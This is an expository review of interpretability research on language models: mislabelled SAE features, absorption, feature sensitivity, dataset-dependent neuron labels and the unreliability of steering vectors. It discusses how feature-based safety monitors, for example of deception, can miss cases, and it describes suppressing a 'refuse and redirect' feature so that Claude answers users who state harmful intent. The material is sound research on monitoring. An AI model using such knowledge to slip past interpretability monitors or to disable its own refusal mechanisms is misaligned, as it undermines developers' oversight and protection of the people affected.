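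The paper takes its title from the failure of feature 29/30028, which is labelled "references to coffee" but responds to the token "coff". Llama has a single token for "coffee", but it splits "coffeeshop" and "coffin" into pieces that include "coff". The feature therefore fires on "coffin", and it did not fire on the coffee terms that had activated the reliable layer 18 coffee feature in the café passage.

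Steering with this feature gave mixed evidence about what it represents. At a coefficient of −20, Llama completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The meaning stayed the same but the word changed, as one would expect if the feature tracks a token. But at a coefficient of 10, the prompt "My favorite drink is" led to an answer about coffee, which fits the wrong label. At 50, the output degenerated into "coffee" followed by long runs of fragments such as "ins" and "ees", which look like endings for a word that begins with "coff". A researcher who tried only the drink prompt at a moderate strength would have taken the result as confirmation of a false label.

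A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts (18/6893) shows the same pattern. It also fires on "morsel" and "morals". When the researchers amplified it and asked for a country in North Africa, Llama changed its answer from Algeria to Morocco, which again seems to support the label. But when they amplified it after "My day starts", Llama used the word "morning" three times in a few sentences and never mentioned Morocco.

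The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" (18/14711) fails because of meaning, while the other two fail because of spelling. The feature fires on "exposure" to loud noise and to new ideas, as the label predicts, but also on the exposure of a photograph. Suppressing the feature made Llama stop recommending protective glasses for chemistry experiments. It also made Llama describe camera settings as changing the "way a picture looks", where it had previously written "exposure".

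Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the exposure feature combines several concepts, has a poor description or fails at steering. The evidence favours a poor description. The behaviour of all three features is consistent with the descriptions "the token 'coff'", "words containing 'mor'" and "the word 'exposure' in any sense". The labelling model can produce descriptions like these, since it described one feature in layer 1 as "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". It may have missed the "coff" pattern in layer 29 because the few passages it was given happened to contain words like "coffeeshop".

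But correcting the label would not give developers everything they want. The researchers point out that the aim was to extract features resembling human concepts, and a run of letters is barely a concept. An accurate label for 29/30028 would mainly help people avoid using it as a coffee feature.

### Five coffee features in one layer

Even roughly correct labels may not help anyone choose between features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with labels that mention coffee across Llama's 32 layers, including five in layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguish these five, the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to suit each one. The list for the wine and coffee feature contained five wines and five coffee drinks, and the list for the café feature included "Barista", "Latte art" and "Coffeehouse playlist".

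They recorded how strongly each feature responded to each term and divided each feature's activations by its own maximum, so that features with generally high activations would not dominate. They then rescaled the values again within each list and added them up over the ten terms. In the table below, columns are lists of terms and rows are features. If the labels were reliable, the highest value in each column, shown in bold, would lie on the diagonal.

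| Feature | Wine and coffee terms | General coffee terms | Coffee experience terms | Café terms | Cultural terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee (7546) | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms (9463) | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | **4.16** |
| Coffee-related experiences (15276) | **3.38** | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture (17350) | 2.58 | 1.15 | **1.81** | **4.18** | 3.35 |
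| Coffee and its cultural significance (28590) | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

The intended feature scored highest on only two of the five lists, general coffee terms and cafés, and came fourth on the other three. If the top feature on each list were picked at random, it would be the intended one on two or more lists about 26% of the time, so the test provides little evidence that the labels distinguish between features at all.

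The test is harsh on the labels in some respects. The list for cultural significance contains "Coffee as ritual", "Coffee as community", "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism". A feature for mentions of coffee ought to fire on those phrases, so its high score there fits its label. The wine and coffee feature depends heavily on the preceding words, so isolated terms were a poor test of it. The café feature did clearly best on café terms. The results for the "experiences" feature count more against its label, because it responded weakly to phrases such as "First sip" and "Morning ritual" and far more strongly to a list of drinks.

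Some of the five features were nearly interchangeable for steering, despite their different labels. At a coefficient of 2, three of them made Llama name coffee as its favourite drink. The cultural feature did so at 5. The wine and coffee feature made Llama name a glass of water at 5 and a glass of wine at 10. Someone who only wants text about coffee could use any of several features, but could not tell which ones work from the labels alone.

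The wider set of coffee features had stranger gaps. A layer 27 feature with the broad label "words related to coffee" fired on only two of the researchers' coffee terms, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Only five of the coffee features fired on "macchiato", while other coffee drinks activated more of them.

### Why dictionaries divide concepts

Part of this crowding comes from feature splitting, which also produced Anthropic's eleven San Francisco features. The narrower features would have similar labels and respond to some of the same words. Ronge and colleagues think their five coffee features probably belong to one such cluster. If so, each should still respond to some inputs that the others don't, but the table shows little sign of this except for the café feature.

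Splitting can also cause a broad feature to miss some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), drawing on work by Chanin and colleagues, gives the example of a mathematics feature that does not fire on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead.

The SAE's training loss encourages this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the model represents mathematics with a vector $\mathbf{m}$ and marks algebra by adding a second vector $\mathbf{a}$, where both have length 1 and are at right angles. On a passage about algebra, the SAE must rebuild $\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{a}$. If it uses one feature for each vector, both have an activation of 1, and the sparsity penalty is

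$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda.$$

Alternatively, it can devote one feature to algebraic text, with the decoder vector $(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{a})/\sqrt{2}$. That feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the same sum, so the penalty is

$$\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda.$$

If the mathematics feature stays off, the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is about 29% lower. In SAEs that penalise the number of active features, the penalty falls further, because only one feature is active instead of two. The mathematics feature will still fire on geometry and calculus, so anyone who reads its strongest examples will label it "mathematics" and won't be able to tell from them that it misses algebra.

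This matters more for safety than the coffee examples suggest. If a dictionary has a feature for deception and training has also produced a narrower one for financial fraud, a monitor watching the deception feature could miss fraud because the SAE represents it with the narrower feature instead.

### The same label in three layers

Features 6/25623, 19/12587 and 29/30028 (the "coff" feature) are in different layers but have the same label, "references to coffee". The features in layers 6 and 19 fired on the coffee terms in the café passage, while the one in layer 29 did not. When Ronge and colleagues steered with each feature at a coefficient of 5, the layer 6 feature reduced the output to repetitions of "coffee", the layer 19 feature produced a fluent paragraph about coffee, and the layer 29 feature left the margarita in the output.

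The researchers regard these differences as a significant challenge to any robust mapping between features and concepts. The difference in steering is the weaker evidence, because two correctly labelled features could react differently to the same coefficient. Each SAE learns from one layer independently, and a change in layer 6 passes through many more layers than a change in layer 29. The researchers also observed that the activations of coffee features grow with depth, so a fixed coefficient is probably a smaller relative change in later layers. The difference in activation is more serious, because a person searching the labels for "references to coffee" would find three identical entries, one of which does not respond to the word "coffee".

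### Features that are almost always active

Ronge and colleagues list six features they call hyperactive, each active on more than 90% of tokens. One in layer 1 has a label about symbols and formatting in programming languages, and the researchers think its frequent activation might be understandable. Others have quite specific labels. A feature in layer 30 is supposedly about accountability and oversight in institutions but is active on 93.88% of tokens. Another, in layer 15, is supposedly about climate change but is active on 96.67% (15/3179).

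Such a feature is almost useless as a detector if one looks only at whether it is on. Let $C$ mean that a token comes from a passage about climate change. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(C \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(\text{active})} \leq \frac{P(C)}{0.9667} \approx 1.034\,P(C).$$

If one token in 1,000 comes from such a passage, learning that the feature is active raises the probability that a given token does from 0.1% to at most 0.1034%. The strength of the activation may still be informative, and the label may well describe the texts where the feature activated most strongly.

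Dense features are not necessarily errors. Sun and colleagues argued in 2025 that some have a real function, which is plausible because a model needs certain information at almost every position, such as how far into the text it is. But even if feature 15/3179 has a real function, its climate change label is wrong, because the feature is active on 96.67% of tokens.

Several other features fire most strongly on the marker that Llama places at the start of every text, but none of their labels mentions the start of a text. One of these features, labelled as phrases about weight loss and body shaping, reached an activation of 100.5 on the marker. Even so, two of the labels were a fair guide to steering. Steering with the weight-loss feature and with another for monetary values often produced text that fitted their labels, though the researchers found the model somewhat harder to control than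 usual.

### How often do features miss their own concept?

Anthropic's team had largely left sensitivity to later work. Tian and colleagues measured it on a random sample of features, defining it as how often a feature fires on new text that closely resembles the text that activates it. Their main test used 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of the small model Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary is part of Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs.

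For each feature, the team collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the 10 strongest. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote 10 similar passages, and then they counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. If seven of ten new sentences about watermelon activate a watermelon feature, its sensitivity is 0.7. The team never showed GPT-4.1-mini a label, so a bad label can't make a good feature look insensitive.

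Most features did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, the usual measure, 82 (6.1%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (1.7%) fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so choosing features with high scores is a weak safeguard against low sensitivity.

Chance is unlikely to account for much of this. If a feature truly fired on 90% of similar passages, and the passages were independent, it would fire on five or fewer out of ten about once in 600 tests. About two of 1,347 such features would be expected to do that badly, but 82 did. The failures could also have come from flaws in the generated text, so human judges compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of these passages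 indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

The true rate across the dictionary is uncertain because the team had to exclude many features, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. Some of the excluded features fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and others stopped firing when the team shortened the passages. The exclusions probably removed many rare concepts and many features that depend on long passages, both of which matter for safety. Even so, scaling up from the 82 poor features in the sample of 10,000 gives more than 8,000 in the full dictionary that have excellent scores but miss at least half of what they appear to detect.

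Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger dictionaries are less sensitive on average. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested, including one designed to cope better with scale. More absorption in larger dictionaries could explain the decline, though the experiment does not isolate that cause. The result creates a tradeoff for safety work, because Anthropic's team expected to need far larger dictionaries to capture rare concepts, but enlarging a dictionary seems to make its features less dependable on average.

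In one preliminary result, new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the team added the automated descriptions to the examples it gave the language model. The researchers looked at samples and concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general or imprecise. So the same dictionary had some labels that described their features badly, as well as some features that did not activate on text that even a perfect label would cover.

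The sensitivity rates do not cover every way a label can fail. The "coff" feature might pass this test easily, because a language model shown several passages about coffeeshops would write more of them. The test would not include passages about coffins unless coffins appeared among the examples. The team also did not test whether steering with a feature had the effect its examples suggest.

### What a high label score proves

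A good interpretability score also doesn't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so a measure of whether an SAE has found learned concepts should give their SAEs poor scores.

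The team drew 100 features at random from each SAE and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write the labels. In the main test, a language model was given a label and passages with some tokens highlighted, and judged whether the highlights matched where the feature fired. The team summarised the answers as an AUROC, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correct case above an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

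In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. The team also built a control that used a new random vector each time a token appeared, and it scored close to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but a random network that receives consistent token vectors has enough structure to pass.

Features from a network with random weights can score well because the network still turns the same token into a similar pattern of activity each time. Language consists of many words that each appear only occasionally, so an SAE can pick out those words and a labeller can describe them accurately. A feature that fires on only one token would earn an excellent score with the label "this token". Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In trained models,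 features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract content.

The scores weren't false, but they measured only whether a description predicts activations, which is narrower than readers might assume. A description can predict activations even if the feature isn't part of anything the model has learned. The "coff" feature would also score well if its label were "the token 'coff'".

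The finding has limits. Anthropic's 2023 study found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random transformers when the model had a single layer. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on models that play chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Unlike many words, useful chess concepts do not correspond to single rare tokens. Heap and colleagues argue that an average label score cannot establish that SAEs recover learned concepts from trained language models, though they do not deny that SAEs do so. They recommend that anyone reporting such a score also report it for a random network.

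### Is the dictionary itself at fault?

Better labels would not help if the dictionary had no single feature for the concept in question. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed a score for this problem. They begin with texts in which a concept is either present or absent, and find the one feature that best separates them. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of that feature, and $a_1$ the accuracy of the best remaining feature after they remove it. Half of the texts contain the concept in the ideal case, so guessing gives 0.5. The score is

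$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{L + G}{2}, \qquad L = 2(a_0 - a_1).$$

$L$ is high when no other feature can replace the best one, and $G$ is high when adding features to the best one improves accuracy very little. A concept with one perfect feature of its own would score 1.

In their worked example, from a public SAE for Llama 3 8B, the best feature had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowered the accuracy only to 0.70, so $L$ was 0.10. $G$ was 0.79, and the overall score was about a third. Several features predicted the concept about equally well, but none did so especially well. A monitor built on the best feature alone would be wrong on a quarter of the test texts, however good the feature's label.

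A low score can also mean that a person's concept is broader than the model's. The researchers acknowledge that what counts as one concept depends on how finely someone divides the subject. Toxicity, one of the properties they studied, could reasonably be split into separate features for insults and threats, each of them clear. They address this by supplying labelled examples while training the SAE, so that a reserved feature represents the chosen concept. This improved both the score and the steering, but it gives up one of the attractions of SAEs, the chance of finding a concept that nobody thought to label.

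According to Härle and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that features differ between training runs even when the data, architecture and layer stay the same. A correctly labelled feature in one dictionary may therefore have no close equivalent in a dictionary from another run. A developer can keep using a dictionary that works, but reliability measured on it may not carry over to a replacement. The differences between runs also weaken any inference from "this SAE has no feature for deception" to "this model does not represent deception".

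These studies find faults at every stage of the procedure. The "exposure" label describes an orderly feature too narrowly. The insensitive features in Gemma 2 have coherent examples but unexplained gaps in when they activate, so rewriting their labels would make the labels more accurate without closing the gaps. Feature splitting and differences between training runs come from the SAE, and inspecting one feature at a time is unlikely to reveal them.

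### Are neurons easier to label?

If SAEs cause part of the problem, researchers could study neurons instead. Neurons are part of the model itself, so they do not depend on an SAE's dictionary size or random seed. The objection was that neurons were hard to describe. A 2023 automated study at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B three years later are very different. Roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy" and during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata describes this as one job that grew by sensible steps. A stricter auditor could count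 the spelling pattern and the phrase, which doesn't contain it, as two jobs, and so find a lower percentage of poles with one job. Cammarata says the number is only a rough guide.

More exact tests come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks and one shared one. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the team tested those descriptions in three ways:

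- A language model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The team switched a neuron off and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A language model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

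The 95% figure is the least informative of these, because random text is an easy comparison. A random passage will hardly ever mention a coffin, so the label "references to coffee" could pass this test even if the feature fires on "coff". Near misses such as "coffin" would test the label much better. The repair experiment is stronger evidence than any of the label scores for SAE features described above, because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model's predictions depend on. A network with random weights could not pass it, since it makes no useful predictions to damage or repair.

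Both the descriptions and the repair work best when a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activation range, and that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised sub-networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Inneratom-ai objects that this calculation excludes the shared sub-network. When that sub-network's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than the 8% or so that the original figure suggests. The objection affects how many neurons a person would have to read, but doesn't directly affect whether the descriptions are right. Inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of labels to test the 90% estimate.

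Neurons can have misleading labels too. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that helps the model produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged only by the texts that activate it, and its automated description does not mention John. But what it adds to the residual stream has one simple function. The problem is again that the label is based only on inputs. Labels based on a feature's effects might avoid it. The same researchers have begun to try neurons as safety tools.

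It is too early to conclude that neurons are better units than SAE features. The model, the labelling method and the definition of success all changed between the 2023 result of 1.7% and the 2026 result of 90%. Goodfire's agents could run experiments to refine a description, whereas a language model usually labels SAE features by summarising a handful of passages. Some of the improvement may come from the agents, in which case using them on SAE features would improve those labels too. To measure how much of the difference is due to the units, researchers would need to have the same agents label neurons and SAE features from one model, then test both sets of labels on the same near misses.

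## Does a feature behave the same way in different contexts?

Ronge and colleagues tested whether a feature's response to a word depends on the words around it. They tried three coffee features on single words, short phrases and strings of nonsense, and each feature behaved differently.

The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" (18/7546) fires mainly on whatever follows "cup of" or "drank". It fires on "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A feature in layer 17, whose label covers coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance (17/17320), responds weakly to "coffee" alone and most strongly near a mention of coffee. It fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The feature from the successful demonstration, "mentions of coffee and related terms" (18/9463), fires on "coffee" in any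 context, including after the nonsense words "iwern owk ail", and on the letters "ffe" inside "njowdcoffeekd".

A feature can be sensitive to context without being faulty. Attention can carry the information that the passage is about coffee into the residual stream at "Africa". A feature for coffee's origins should depend on that information, and the layer 17 feature does, in a way that is consistent with its label.

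The drinks feature is harder to judge. Ronge and colleagues consider it too sensitive to context for people to interpret, "at least with its current description". A different description, "whatever someone is drinking", would fit nearly everything the feature did. It would cover the feature's activation on poison, its inactivity on "coffee" alone, and the glasses of water and wine that appeared when the researchers amplified it. On that reading, the feature uses context properly and only its label is wrong.

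The feature that fires on "coffee" everywhere seems the most dependable of the three, but only because its concept is little more than a word. A deception monitor has to distinguish a model that is deceiving its user from one that is summarising a novel about a swindler, so a feature that fired on "lie" in every context would be useless. Safety work therefore needs features that respond to context in the way their labels imply, but Ronge and colleagues found that a label doesn't indicate how sensitive its feature is.

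The test covered only a few words before or after the word of interest, so it could not show whether a feature behaves the same way when the type of text changes, for instance from web pages to conversations.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a label for an individual neuron can fit one collection of text and fail on another. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most.

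The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated neuron 221 in the last layer most strongly were questions about what songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and confidently labelled the neuron, but each collection would have led to a different label.

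Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. People looking for patterns agreed that 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons contained one, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions. A clear theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

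This happens because each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. Suppose a direction overlaps a little with both song titles and dates. Quora has many questions about songs and few sentences that open with a date, so its top ten will all be about songs.

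Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted common words in each group. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation within one collection. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but nobody could have identified those pairs from one collection alone.

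SAE features should have less of this problem than BERT's neurons if each one overlaps with fewer concepts. But the labelling procedure has the same weakness. The labels that Ronge and colleagues tested come from one public collection, SlimPajama, which is mostly web text. The label "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" may fairly summarise the passages that scored highest there, but not those that would score highest in other text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For an SAE, that could mean labelling each feature separately from web pages, conversations and code, and distrusting labels that differ across the three.

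### How absorption removes a context

Relabelling cannot help when absorption stops a feature from firing in some of the contexts it should cover, as happened with the mathematics feature on algebra. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced an example through Gemma 2 2B. They studied the first letters of words because the correct answer is always clear.

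Feature 6510 in one of the model's layer 3 dictionaries seems to mean "starts with S". It fired on every S-word in a sample prompt except "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. The examples for feature 1085 are all variants of "short".

To find out whether feature 1085 also carried the information about the letter, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise words beginning with S. The probe's weights define a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. This is only about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510, which must therefore be about 0.6. But feature 1085 also fires about five times as strongly. If $a$ is a typical activation of feature 6510, the two features add these amounts along the S direction:

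$$\underbrace{0.6 \times a}_{\text{6510 on a typical S-word}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{0.12 \times 5a = 0.6a}_{\text{1085 on "short"}}$$

The contributions are about equal. When the team switched off feature 1085, the model became much less likely to answer that "short" begins with S. After they removed the S component from feature 1085, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The model represented the letter throughout, but anyone monitoring feature 6510 would have concluded that it did not.

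An artificial example shows that this failure comes from the way concepts are nested. Chanin and colleagues generated data from four known features and trained an SAE with four units on it. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of the examples, occurred only alongside a more general feature present in 25%. The SAE's unit for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The share of cases it caught was

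$$\frac{25\% - 5\%}{25\%} = 80\%.$$

The 80% is an average of 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on the specific ones. If the specific cases rose from one-fifth to three-fifths of the general feature's cases after deployment, the unit would catch only 40%, even though neither the model nor the SAE had changed. A test on typical text would not reveal this drop.

Absorption also undermines steering. Clamping a general feature to zero does nothing in cases that a specific feature has absorbed, because the general feature is already at zero there and the specific feature still supplies the concept. A developer who switched off a general deception feature could therefore leave the absorbed kinds of deception unaffected.

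To measure how common the problem is, the team calculated

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the linear probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The researchers counted a token as absorbed only if all the general features for its letter were inactive and one other feature, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. This measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features together replace the general one or where the general feature fires weakly. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more frequent in larger and sparser SAEs. Reducing sparsity made letter features miss fewer cases, but also made them fire more often on the wrong words.

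First letters may be an extreme case, because almost any common word could have its own feature that represents the first letter in place of the general feature for that letter. Chanin and colleagues did not measure absorption for concepts such as deception, where the rate could be quite different.

### Does steering work on every prompt?

The successful features in the Llama replication steered more than one prompt. The sadness feature worked on the story about going blind and also turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one. The "would have" feature worked on both the photosynthesis prompt and the open-ended prompt "I am going to". The best tests on large samples of prompts come from a related technique.

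A steering vector is a direction that researchers build from contrasting prompts, without an SAE. In the most studied method, each training example is a question $x_i$ with one answer that shows the desired behaviour, $y_i^+$, and one that does not, $y_i^-$. Researchers record the residual stream $\mathbf{a}$ at each answer and average the differences over $N$ examples:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^+) - \mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

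They then add a multiple of $\mathbf{s}$ to the residual stream while the model answers new questions. To measure the effect, they use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible tokens before converting them into probabilities. The margin $m$ is the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other one, and the effect of steering is

$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

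If $\Delta m$ is negative, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other answer. A failure rate for steering vectors does not carry over to SAE features, or vice versa, because they are different objects. But steering with either usually pushes the residual stream in one fixed direction whatever the prompt, and later layers may respond to that push differently in different contexts.

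In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual prompts, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets covering subjects such as personality, flattery and attitudes to being corrected. In every dataset, steering pushed the model's behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended on some prompts, and in several datasets this happened on nearly half of them.

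Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. On one dataset about accepting correction, steering worked better when the desired answer was B, and on another about self-awareness it worked better when the answer was A. The vectors had this bias even though the team had randomised which letter was the desired answer in the training data. On many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

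The same study tested steering vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the altered ones, though their effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for safety work, because developers most want to steer a model when it is behaving unusually.

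A follow-up paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), gives clearer figures for the failures. It tested Llama 2 7B on 36 of these datasets, with 250 training examples and 500 test examples per dataset. Vectors built from each of seven styles of training prompt moved the margin in the right direction on average, but about a third of all test examples still moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

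A positive average can hide this because large successes outweigh small failures. Suppose steering raises the margin by 2 on 67 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 33. The average change is

$$\frac{67 \times 2 - 33 \times 1}{100} = 1.01,$$

which looks like a success. If the effects followed a bell curve, a failure rate of one third would mean that their standard deviation was about 2.3 times their average.

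The failure rate counts a tiny drop in the margin the same as a large one, and many drops would not change the model's answer. The rate shows how unpredictable the push is, but a user might notice far fewer failures. All of the prompts were multiple-choice questions, so the rate for ordinary writing could be higher or lower.

Braun and colleagues found two geometric measures that predict which datasets produce effective steering vectors. The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference for each training example. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it resembles them less when they are more scattered. If half of the differences point in one direction and half point at right angles to it, the average points halfway between them and has a similarity of only 0.71 with each.

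The second is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer. The researchers projected the activations onto the line between the two averages and computed the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of each group along that line and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If both groups form bell curves of equal width, about 2% of activations lie closer to the wrong mean when $d'$ is 4, and about 31% when it is 1. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

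These results suggest that steering fails when a single direction describes the behaviour poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that became public in February 2026, develops this explanation, arguing that models often represent behaviours in ways that one added vector cannot capture. The thesis uses the same model and 36 datasets, so it does not replicate the finding independently.

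Early evidence suggests that an SAE feature's effect on a particular prompt depends on what the feature connects to later in the model. In a May 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an Anthropic team described two similar-looking features for "green" that promote and suppress completely different later features. A language model was modestly better at predicting which of several features would steer a given prompt when it had information about these connections.

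### A refusal feature that worked on 129 questions

One feature has steered a safety-relevant behaviour much more consistently than most of these vectors. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single feature raised it to 93%.

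The number of correct answers fell from 129 to 62, then recovered to 120. The feature came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features shared by several layers. On ordinary text, it fires when the assistant identifies harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the team calls it "refuse and redirect".

The team also worked out why suppressing the refusal feature helps. Claude's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, normally find the correct answer and carry it forward. After the harmful statement, the refusal feature combined with features for harmful phrases to weaken attention to the correct answer. Other features still marked that answer as correct in about 93% of cases, so the information was usually present but unused. Suppressing the refusal feature shifted attention back to the correct answer. This explanation makes the result stronger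 evidence than a change in output alone would be.

Under this explanation, suppressing the harm-detection features on the correct answer should also have removed the interference, but it did not consistently restore accuracy. Making the wrong answer seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. The team suggests that Claude may detect harm through many features and layers, while a single feature has more control over refusal.

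The test covers a narrow range of contexts. All 129 questions used the same format, the same kind of added statement and the same model, and the team tested the feature on the questions where they had noticed it. Even for new questions of this type, 120 successes out of 129 are consistent with a true success rate of about 87% to 96%. The team found similar feature interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but reported steering results only for the multiple-choice questions. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

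The intervention also made Claude give correct answers to people who had stated a harmful purpose. The experiment is good evidence that a feature can control a behaviour across more than a hundred prompts, although developers would seldom want this effect.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A developer can also use features to watch a model without steering it. The obvious rival is a linear probe like the one Chanin and colleagues used. The two detectors estimate the probability that a concept is present as follows:

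$$p_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad p_{\text{feature}} = \sigma(\alpha f_i(\mathbf{x}) + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The probe learns a weight for every entry of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, possibly thousands. The feature detector uses one SAE activation $f_i$ and learns only two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, though other versions combine several features. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, so researchers hoped that a detector built on a few meaningful features would generalise better to unfamiliar text.

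In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this hope on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They used new kinds of jailbreak as the unfamiliar data. Linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE detectors did worse. This was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result on a wider range of shifts. Ordinary linear probes generalised better than detectors built on a single SAE feature. The eight tests included texts in another language, altered names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of grammar and logic tasks.

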